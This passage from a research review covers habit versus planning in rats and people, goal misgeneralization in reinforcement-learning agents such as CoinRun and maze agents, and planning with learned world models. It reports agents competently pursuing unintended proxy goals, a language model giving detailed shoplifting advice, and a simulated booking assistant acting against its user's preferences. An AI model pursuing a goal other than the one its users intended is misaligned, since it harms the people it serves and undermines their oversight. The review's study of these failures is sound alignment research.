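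The effect of overtraining also depends on how the animals are trained. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reported the opposite result. Rats that can choose between two responses during training may stay flexible however long they practise, according to work that de Wit and colleagues review. Habits also form more readily when food becomes available at intervals than when it follows a set number of presses.

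More training may not always shift behaviour in the same direction. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of rats for 2, 8 or 16 days before devaluing the food. Only the rats trained for 8 days adjusted. Two days is hardly overtraining, so a rat that ignores devaluation has not necessarily formed a habit through long practice.

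### Which system gets control

A brain that can both plan and act from habit needs some way to settle which of the two controls the next action. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed one in 2005. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition* summarises their theory as having two systems. A "tree" system builds a model of the task and searches it for the best sequence of actions, while a "cache" system records which action yields the most reward in each situation but not where the action leads. They placed the tree in the prefrontal cortex and the cache in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deeper in the brain. Later studies placed the planning system in a neighbouring part of the striatum instead, but kept the distinction between the two systems.

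In the theory, each system estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the less uncertain system takes control. Early in training the tree is less uncertain, because a few experiences are enough to learn that pressing leads to pellets and that pellets are good. The cache learns more slowly, since it has to pass value back from the food to the actions that came before it. With enough practice the cache's estimate becomes very precise, while the tree's remains somewhat noisy because every search step adds error.

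In an invented example, the margin of error after 20 pellets might be 0.3 for tree search and 0.8 for cached values, so the rat plans. After 2,000 pellets, the margin for cached values has fallen to 0.05, but search noise keeps the margin for tree search at 0.2, so the rat acts from habit.

This would explain why overtraining makes behaviour rigid, and why it might not affect every action equally. An action just before the reward needs little search, so tree search should control it for longer. Results from mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* fit this prediction. After long training, the mice's lever pressing no longer responded to devaluation, but their licking and their checks of the food tray still did.

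The theory also suggests a weakness in choosing between systems by their uncertainty. The cache's uncertainty falls with experience. Because the nausea happened away from the lever, it did not update the cached value of pressing, so the uncertainty stays low even though the value is now wrong. An artificial agent that switched between a stored policy and a planner according to their uncertainty in training could make the same mistake.

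### Changed rewards and changed routes

Between storing a finished value and planning from scratch, there is a third option. An agent can store predictions of where it will end up and work out what those places are worth when it has to choose. This store is called the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives its definition. With a reward $R(s')$ that depends only on the state, it is

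$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s') \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big], \qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,s')\,R(s').$$

$M^{\pi}(s,s')$ is the number of times the agent expects to visit state $s'$ if it starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')$ is 1 when the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ gives later visits less weight. To compute the value of $s$, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward there and sums the results.

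An agent learns two routes, with no discounting. Room A leads to C and then to E, which holds 10 points. Room B leads to D and then to F, which holds 1 point, so the agent prefers A. Then either E and F swap rewards, or C and D swap exits, so that C leads to F and D leads to E. Either change makes B the better start. The agent learns about the change by starting from C and D, without returning to A or B, and then has to choose between A and B.

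| What the agent stores | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the exits swap |
|---|---|---|
| Finished values | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Predicted future states | B (right) | A (wrong) |
| A map of single steps, searched when choosing | B (right) | B (right) |

The agent that predicts states has stored "A ends in E". Once it learns that E is worth only 1 point, it can immediately rate A as a poor choice. After the exits change, the stored prediction is false until the agent walks the route from A again. A planner builds the route from single steps, so it only needs to learn that C now leads to F to correct the route.

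Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, made this comparison in people. In their first experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of images that led to rewards and rated which starting image they preferred. Some games then swapped the rewards, some swapped the links between images, and some changed nothing. Participants revised their preferences more after the rewards changed than after the links changed, even though both changes affected the starting images' values equally. They also took longer to respond after the links changed.

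A second experiment tested whether people do worse after links change only because they learn new links more slowly than new rewards. Participants steered a character through the rooms of a castle. In an extra condition, the experimenters added a large reward in one of the final rooms, which changed the best choice in the room before it. Only a reward had changed, but the participants' stored prediction of where they would go from that middle room was now out of date. They did about as badly as when the links changed, and worse than after an ordinary change in reward, so slow learning of links can't account for the result.

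When the links changed, participants still adjusted more than in the control games, which stored predictions alone can't explain. Momennejad and colleagues therefore fitted a model that mixes planning with stored predictions. They treat it as a rough approximation, because people might also use planning or memory between choices to update their stored predictions.

Outcome devaluation changes only what an outcome is worth. A rat that stops pressing a lever after the food is devalued is sensitive to the food's current value, but it might be relying on a stored association between pressing and pellets, without any search. To show planning, an experimenter also has to change which outcomes the actions lead to.

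### Five failed attempts to create a human habit

The evidence from rats would be easier to extend to people if practice also made people's behavior rigid. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in participants who had eaten their fill of a snack. Those who had trained for three days responded more for that snack than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues later tried and failed five times to produce a habit by extending practice, including twice by repeating the Tricomi experiment.

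| Task | Participants | Amounts of practice compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key for coins, some of which later cost points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture |
| Press a key for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

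None of the experiments showed that longer practice made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the shock task, participants cut their responses by 74% on the side where the experimenter had disconnected the electrodes, and by only 2% on the other side. For the coin task and both snack tasks, the data were about four times as likely if practice had no effect on this sensitivity as if it had one. The noise task's results were less clear, but participants who had 96 practice trials adjusted, if anything, better than those who had 48.

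These results don't show that people lack habits. Participants did sometimes respond for devalued outcomes, especially in the snack tasks, but extra practice didn't make them do it more. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to keep the goal in mind.

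A more basic problem is that the devaluation test doesn't measure habit and planning separately. Someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or a weak ability to plan, and someone who stops may have a habit that planning has overridden. This matters in psychiatry, where people with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to keep responding after devaluation. De Wit and colleagues suspect impaired planning is the reason, although many researchers had described this behavior as an excess of habit.

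More recent methods have had some success in inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a mobile game made people less sensitive to devaluation. The more engaged players tended to stay flexible, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes inflexible responding after a session of about an hour. However, the researchers excluded roughly half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and they haven't yet compared their measure with other tests of habit. Human habits can probably be produced in a laboratory, but the number of repetitions seems a poor guide to when they will appear.

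### When a confused planner looks like a habit

Many studies of people use a different method, the two-step task. A participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage. In *Active inference and the two-step task*, each option leads to its usual second stage with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. The participant then makes another choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift over time.

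The informative trials are those where a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose option X usually leads to the red stage, but this time it led to the blue stage, which gave a reward. A model-free learner repeats X because a reward followed it, while a planner switches to option Y because Y leads to blue more reliably. In the original experiments, people's choices fell between these patterns, which researchers took as evidence that people used both systems.

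Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) questioned that conclusion in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. The 45 participants who received these instructions, across two versions of the task, made mostly model-based choices and showed little sign of simple model-free learning. Simulations showed that when pure planners misunderstand the task, their choices can look like a mixture of the two systems, and the researchers found that many participants do misunderstand it.

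For example, a participant might believe that a rare transition means the routes have changed. If X unexpectedly leads to blue and blue pays off, she chooses X again because she expects it to lead to blue from now on. She is planning, but a model-free learner would make the same choice.

This reinterpretation is disputed. Other researchers repeated the experiment with the improved instructions and 59 participants. They still found a mixture of model-free learning and planning, even after excluding everyone who had answered questions about the task incorrectly. When they kept the options in fixed positions on the screen, the sign of model-free learning became somewhat stronger, perhaps because participants could associate each picture with a hand movement. The task can also make model-free learning look like planning. Some model-free strategies use regularities in where rewards have recently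 appeared, and in simulations the standard analyses classify these strategies as planning.

The two-step measure also agrees poorly with devaluation tests. In the studies de Wit and colleagues review, people with higher model-based scores adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but model-free scores were unrelated to how much people kept responding for it. In an exploratory analysis of the mobile-game experiment, model-free learning was unexpectedly associated with flexible behaviour, while model-based learning was related to neither flexible nor habitual behaviour. Model-free learning and habit may be close in theory, but it is doubtful that a test for one can be used to measure the other.

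### Using the tests on artificial agents

An experimenter can give an artificial agent the same two tests, changing either the value of an outcome or a route to one and leaving everything else the same. Running each test on a separate copy of one trained agent would prevent learning in one test from affecting the other, as it may in animals and people. Which tests the agent passes could then indicate whether it uses precomputed values, stored predictions or step-by-step planning, if those were the only possibilities.

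The tests are informative only if the agent can learn about the change, either because it keeps learning or because the experimenter supplies the new reward or route in a form it can use. A rat keeps learning in its home cage, so it can find out there that the pellets make it ill. A network with fixed weights that doesn't receive the reward as an input has no way to detect the change, so it is certain to persist in its old behavior.

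Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a network searches, because it might have a stored rule for each change, like the fifth policy in the corridor. Neuroscientists support their behavioural tests with brain imaging and with lesions in animals, and claims about a network's mechanism need comparable evidence from inside the network. There is also little reason to expect a network to shift from planning to habit as training continues. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, that shift comes from competition between two systems, which a single trained network may not have.

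Devaluation also differs from the situation that produces goal misgeneralization. The rat learned to press for pellets while it wanted them, and the experimenter then changed their value. In the corridor with the green wall, the coin's value stayed the same, but the agent may never have been pursuing the coin. Moving the coin is a simpler and more direct way to find out than changing its value.

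## Experiments that move the goal after training

A direct way to test whether an agent has learned the wrong goal is to train it with the reward always in the same place, then move the reward and watch where the agent goes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this test in several video games and gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. Each agent was an amortized policy, a feedforward network that turned the current screen image into an action in one pass, with no memory, world model or built-in search.

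The researchers trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. The games came from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

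### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. During testing, the researchers put it in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

The agent's score overstates how much it pursues the coin, because any agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reproduced the agent and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand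 wall with the coin visible behind it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test by hiding the coin from the agent's view. The agent's average reward hardly changed. They used an agent with memory and trained it with a different algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on PPO or on a network that sees only one frame.

Langosco's team reduced the failure by putting the coin in a random location in just 2% of training levels. The agent then went for the coin far more reliably in testing, and more randomization helped further. The network could evidently learn to pursue coins, but it hadn't done so before because running right earned the same reward and was apparently easier to learn.

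### Corners, colours and spare keys

The same thing happened in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Generalization improved as the region grew, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised them somewhat, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. Presumably a mouse that heads for the corner loses little reward while the cheese is always nearby.

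In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs where it had to cross the red line to get there. If the designers wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, though training gave no evidence of whether colour or shape mattered.

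Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and traced the apparent preference for colour over shape to individual colour channels. A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent that has learned to find its goal in the green grid will detect a yellow gem but may not detect a red line at all. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

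Which grid an agent relied on was arbitrary and could change with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. The explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one stayed highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

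Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a flaw in the original test. Shrinking the image for the network made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. Without this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the finding holds. However, "prefers yellow" is a poor description of what those agents had learned.

The keys and chests game, earlier called keys and boxes, distinguishes pursuing a means (collecting keys) from pursuing an end (opening chests). When there were twice as many keys as chests in testing, Langosco's agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. One likely reason is that the agent had keys to pursue more often than chests, and collecting keys nearly always led to reward in training.

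Sometimes this agent detected the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. It was pursuing a recognisable goal, but not competently, so a single run can contain both kinds of failure.

Language models show a milder attraction to keys. In grids where a key opened nothing, the language model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) still picked it up in 17% of its runs. The researchers suspect the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

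### A wall the agent could walk through

As in the corridor example, moving the coin does not show whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. Langosco's team distinguished between these two possibilities by letting the agent pass through the end wall.

The test also used the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates the value of the current state. The other part, the actor, chooses actions. During training, the critic's estimates help determine whether an action turned out better than expected, and the training method adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic. In these agents, both parts received their input from the same image-processing layers.

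The researchers first measured the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to states just before the wall. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached it.

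This counts against the simple account that the actor and critic share one internal objective, reaching the wall. If the critic's values had guided behaviour, the agent would have stopped at the wall or turned back. The critic had learned a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned a different proxy for what the critic assigned high value. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They point out that this mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values.

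The test doesn't rule out every internal objective. The actor might have one, such as getting as far right as possible, since a planner with that objective would also walk through the wall. But the actor could behave this way without an objective, just as the lander could follow red ground without a plan. The researchers say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network learns to run its own optimization process.

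The mismatch also matters for search. A planner that used this critic as its value network would presumably go to the wall and stay there, while the actor from the same training run would go past it. Neither would seek the coin. The study did not include this comparison, but the mismatch suggests that replacing an amortized policy with search could replace one wrong goal with another.

### Agents and devices

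For their formal version of the distinction between the two failures, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a framework from Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the path an agent takes. Either an "agent" with some goal produced the path, or a "device" with a fixed set of responses did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

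The expression on the left is the probability of the path if its maker were pursuing a reward function $R$, averaged over all candidate rewards. The expression on the right is the probability of the path if a device $d$ had produced it, averaged over all devices. The weights $\eta$ are priors, which represent how plausible each reward or device was before anyone saw the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in testing and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that this definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

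The researchers tested this in a 20-by-20 grid. A goal-directed agent mostly steps towards some target square. A device detects only the type of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and has one response to each type. The researchers generated four types of path with scripts rather than trained networks.

| Scripted path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
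|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean more probable paths. The method attributed the wandering path to a device and the other three to an agent, including the one that went efficiently to the wrong square. This is the intended result, but the researchers designed the paths to be clear examples of each type.

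The test classifies behaviour and can't show how a policy computes. A table could list, for each of the 400 squares, a direction along a shortest route to the goal's old position. It would be a purely amortized policy, since it compares no alternatives, yet it would produce the path in the second row and the test would classify it as an agent with near certainty. It avoids the "device" label only because the devices in this setup receive so little information. With a richer set of devices, the classification could change.

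A useful prior over objectives is also hard to choose, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The researchers computed these probabilities only in the gridworld, so the judgment that the CoinRun agent is competent is still based on watching it play.

### Could the agent have done what was intended?

A policy that earns low reward while acting purposefully might lack the ability to do the intended task. Shah and colleagues therefore added the condition that a system shows goal misgeneralization only if it is capable of the intended goal in the new setting and its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They count a system as capable if tuning it to do the task would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Their definition, which they call provisional, applies to any learning system, whether or not it searches or represents a goal internally.

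CoinRun is less clear-cut by this standard than it first appears. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their PPO agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. An agent that can't detect the coin may not count as capable of fetching it. But Armstrong and colleagues raised the coin collection rate to 71.70% with 100,000 further training steps, compared with 200 million for their standard agent. That looks like quick tuning, although their method is proprietary and may have changed more than the agent's goal.

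In the most informative case in Shah's paper, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It isn't told the order, but in training it learned to follow a partner bot that often visited the spheres correctly. The researchers then substituted a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this bot across a landscape full of obstacles, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.

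Flipping the same agent's view upside down left it stuck near the top of the map, doing nothing coherent. One trained policy therefore failed in both ways, depending on what had changed. The flipped view disrupted its navigation, while with the misleading bot it could still navigate, but following the bot no longer led to success. Nobody designed this agent to misgeneralize, so it is better evidence than most of the other examples.

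Shah's remaining examples cover several kinds of system:

| System | Conditions that shaped its behaviour | What changed | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent collecting apples among monsters | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Episodes of 200 steps, where it often destroyed all the monsters | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Agent chopping trees while it continued to learn | Early clumsiness, when faster chopping always paid | Its own growing skill | Cleared the forest and earned almost nothing for a long time |
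| Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters | Ten example dialogues, each with two unknown variables | Sums with no unknowns | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |
| InstructGPT, a language model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless | Probably mostly harmless requests | A request for help with shoplifting | Gave detailed advice |

These examples aren't equally strong. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told the people rating answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the reward may have favoured the shoplifting advice. That would be an error in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization. Gopher's question is competent only in that it fits the pattern of the examples. The tree-chopping agent eventually learned to leave enough trees, but when the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, it drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

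Shah's team also gives a toy example in which the failing policy does compare options. An assistant learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice, and scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights for these are −1, −5 and −3. Both times the assistant watched, she took a night flight because it was the only nonstop one. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices equally well, and the assistant happens to learn them.

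Suppose Alice can choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 8. By her own weights they score −4 and −11, so she wants the day flight. The assistant scores them 4 and 10 and books the night flight. Its search works perfectly, but it has the wrong goal because, as with the CoinRun agent, the training cases were consistent with more than one objective.

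### Choices between unfamiliar objects

Most of these tests check whether an agent picks one particular proxy. They provide little evidence about the common expectation that an amortized policy's behaviour won't stay orderly across many new situations. Brown and Young (2026) tested this more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pairing.

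If the agents were acting erratically, their choices between different pairs would have little to do with one another. The researchers instead gave each object a single score for each agent and predicted choices from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

An object that scores 1 point more than another should win about 73% of the time. For 108 agents, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairings. The agents had never trained with two objects in a maze, so training had not required this consistency. The measure only compares how often an agent reached each object, so it could be high even if the agent often reached neither.

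Shape mattered more than colour in these agents, the reverse of what the results with the yellow gem suggested. Some of the agents trained on one goal object and then on another, and they often kept pursuing features of the first object even when those features were irrelevant to the second goal. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history, using a model that represents what an agent values with ten numbers. The numbers summarize the agents' choices, and a good fit doesn't show that the networks contain anything like those numbers. The study also used only one random seed per agent and one type of network and task, and seeds had mattered a lot in the colour experiments.

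### Training that separates the goals

The most dependable remedy so far is to train on situations where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. These needn't be very different from the usual ones. Shah's CoinRun agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last 20% of it. Training on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 also corrected the shield-collecting agent's behaviour, because the agent then encountered situations with no monsters.

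The number of such situations an agent needs varies by task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports experiments with feedforward PPO agents in three grid games. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games still pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third game, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

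Regret-based training tries to make better use of the rare levels by using an automated adversary to find levels where the agent scores far below the best possible score, then training the agent on them more often. With cheese usually in the corner, every regret-based method tested taught the agent the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished the two goals. The strongest version, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score in each, performed well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

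The best possible score is rarely known in a real training run, so the practical versions used the highest score the agent had reached on a level. This worked badly for keys and chests. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom reached a high score by luck, so its shortfall looked small and the adversary neglected the levels the agent most needed. One practical version did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. If no training level separated the goals, the adversary could find one only if its edits could create it.

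Other remedies use information from outside the original training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 records of a maze agent's behaviour, and in 80% of queries its output mentioned that the cheese and the corner coincided. They then trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences between runs with the cheese elsewhere, and used it to continue training the agent in its original mazes. This improved generalization for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region they tested. It didn't help when the cheese had always been in the same spot, because the agent still never trained in a maze where the cheese was away from the corner.

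An agent can also ask for help while acting. Trinh and Nguyen found that asking a supervisor consistently improved performance in CoinRun, but agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. This makes sense if the agent doesn't register the coin, because moving the coin would then give it no reason to hesitate. In Armstrong's method, a person chooses between two candidate goals, so the agent needs very little feedback, but it first has to explore levels where the goals differ.

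Outside games, it may still be hard to find situations that separate the goals. For a system in wider use, many features stay constant in training, and its developers may not think to vary the important one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also assumes that the reward remains correct in those unusual situations, which is not guaranteed outside a game.

By 2026 researchers had reproduced the basic result with different algorithms, networks and tasks, so there is little doubt that it happens. It is much less clear how often it happens when no one arranges for it. Shah's team acknowledges that it deliberately constructed many of its examples and that these give little evidence of frequency. The same is true of the games in which researchers moved the coin or the cheese.

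An amortized policy can competently pursue the wrong goal when its training was varied enough to teach robust skills but not to distinguish the intended goal from others. Langosco's team notes that agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions, which stop working when the environment changes. The CoinRun agent had trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, so its running and jumping carried over to new ones. But the coin had been in the same place in all of them, so training did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching that place.

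## Experiments with agents that plan through a learned model

The CoinRun agent acted without planning. An agent that planned and had the coin as its goal would presumably have turned back for it, if its learned world model still predicted well after the shift.

The cleanest way to test whether planning helps is to compare the same trained agent with planning on and off after the same shift. Researchers have more often compared different planners with one another, so evidence on this question is limited.

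### Search in training and search in use

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues removed or altered the search in different parts of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game instead of receiving the rules. They tested these changes on control tasks, Atari games and Go on a small board. Search helped most during training, where it gave the policy better targets and the system better data. Planning alone was not enough to produce strong generalization.

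Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, is more positive about planning when the agent chooses an action. The planner uses attention to consider only the parts of the situation that matter for the current step. Zhao reports that this significantly improved performance on tasks outside the training set. The two results are compatible because Zhao also changed how the agent represents the task.

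Search during training can also make search in use unnecessary, even when the problems become much larger. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained a system on puzzles such as Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order. The system knows the rules exactly and learns only to estimate how far each action leaves it from the goal. During training it explores the action with the highest score

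$$f(s,a) = g(s) + w\,Q_\theta(s,a),$$

where $g(s)$ is minus the number of steps taken so far, $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the learned estimate of the return still to come (minus the number of steps left), and $w$ sets how much the search relies on that estimate. Each search produces data that improve $Q_\theta$, and the improved $Q_\theta$ guides the next search.

The researchers count a training puzzle as solved when the search examines no more positions than the plan has steps, which means the learned values lead straight to the goal without correction from the search. After training on Blocksworld puzzles with fewer than 30 blocks, the system solved puzzles with 488 blocks without search. These puzzles differed from the training puzzles only in size, with more than 16 times as many blocks.

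This is a striking success for a policy that acts without consulting a world model, and it is evidence that learned policies don't always fail on unfamiliar problems. The network's design helps, because it represents a puzzle as a set of facts, such as "block 3 is on block 2", and applies the same learned function to every fact of the same type, however many there are. Blocksworld also has a simple general strategy of taking the stacks apart and rebuilding them. For harder puzzles such as Sokoban, where a compact policy that always works may not exist, Aichmüller and colleagues use the learned values to speed up search instead. In another domain, Floortile, the system never solved all its training puzzles.

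### Planning towards a picture

Some agents must plan from camera images alone, without a list of facts or rules. Many recent planners for this setting use a latent world model, which predicts how a compressed description of the image, called the latent state, will change. They typically search as PlaNet does, but score each sequence of actions by how close its predicted outcome is to an image of the goal. An encoder network converts the current image and the goal image into latent states, and a predictor network estimates the latent states that the actions would lead to.

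If $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the predicted latent state after $k$ steps and $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal image, the planner is looking for

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_k \,\lVert \hat z_{t+k} - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where the weights $w_k$ say how much each step counts.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, compared several of these planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which a small round pusher must push a T-shaped block into a given position. In situations like those in training, planners using the world models LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM succeeded in 94%, 92% and 78% of runs, while a purely amortized policy that imitated an expert succeeded in 75%. On a second task, moving a cube, the imitator succeeded in 84% of runs, more than LeWM and PLDM and slightly less than DINO-WM's 86%, so planning had no consistent advantage. The researchers didn't test the imitator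 after a shift, so the results don't show whether planning holds up better there.

The first shifted test took starting positions and goals from runs of a random policy instead of an expert. This change alone reduced LeWM's success rate from 94% to 50.8% and DINO-WM's from 92% to 20%. The next tests changed one feature of the scene at a time.

| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
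| Nothing further | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

LeWM's performance fell more when the background changed colour than with any change to the block's shape, even though colour affects only appearance, while a new size or shape also changes how the block moves when the pusher hits it. LeWM performed better with green backgrounds than with red, blue or purple ones, probably because the usual scene contains a green marker. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task, a problem that more search can't correct.

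These numbers probably overstate how badly such planners do in general. The agent followed each plan for 25 steps before replanning and had only 50 steps in total, so it had at most one chance to correct itself. Small differences between rows also mean little, since the results under each change look like counts out of 50 runs. A new pusher shape did not affect PLDM, and DINO-WM's success rate was already low. But LeWM lost about half or more of its remaining success under every change in the table, so it was far less robust than one might hope a planner would be.

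### Prediction error is a poor warning

Maes and colleagues tested whether prediction error can be used to predict when a planner will fail, as it should if planners fail because their models predict badly. They measured the error on 256 runs in each of four conditions, ranging from familiar expert data to random behaviour in a scene where many features had changed. Average error rose as conditions became less familiar, but within each condition, the errors in successful runs overlapped heavily with those in failed runs.

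A model's prediction error may be an unreliable sign of planning success because a planner only needs the model to rank plans correctly. A model can be wrong about many details and still rank the best plan first, while a small error can reverse the order of two plans. The planning error bounds discussed earlier assume the model is accurate everywhere, so they don't show that error along one path reliably predicts success.

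In the same study, a planner's choices led it outside its model's range. TD-MPC2, which plans with learned predictions of reward and value, succeeded in only 12% of Push-T runs and 4% of cube runs after training on a fixed dataset. The expert's paths stayed within the region of latent states that the data covered, while TD-MPC2's quickly left it. The researchers think its unusual actions caused prediction errors. When TD-MPC2 could collect its own data on other control tasks, it performed about as well as a strong model-free method or better, so the algorithm itself wasn't broken. Ross and Bagnell's helicopter example describes the same kind of failure and has a similar remedy.

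### Updating the model during use

Unlike a fixed policy, a planner can compare what its model predicted with what happened after each action. It can use the difference to correct the model without being given a reward or told the right action.

After each executed part of a plan, AdaJEPA (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) makes one small adjustment to a few layers of its learned model, using the five most recent observations, and then plans again. It restores the original weights at the end of each attempt.

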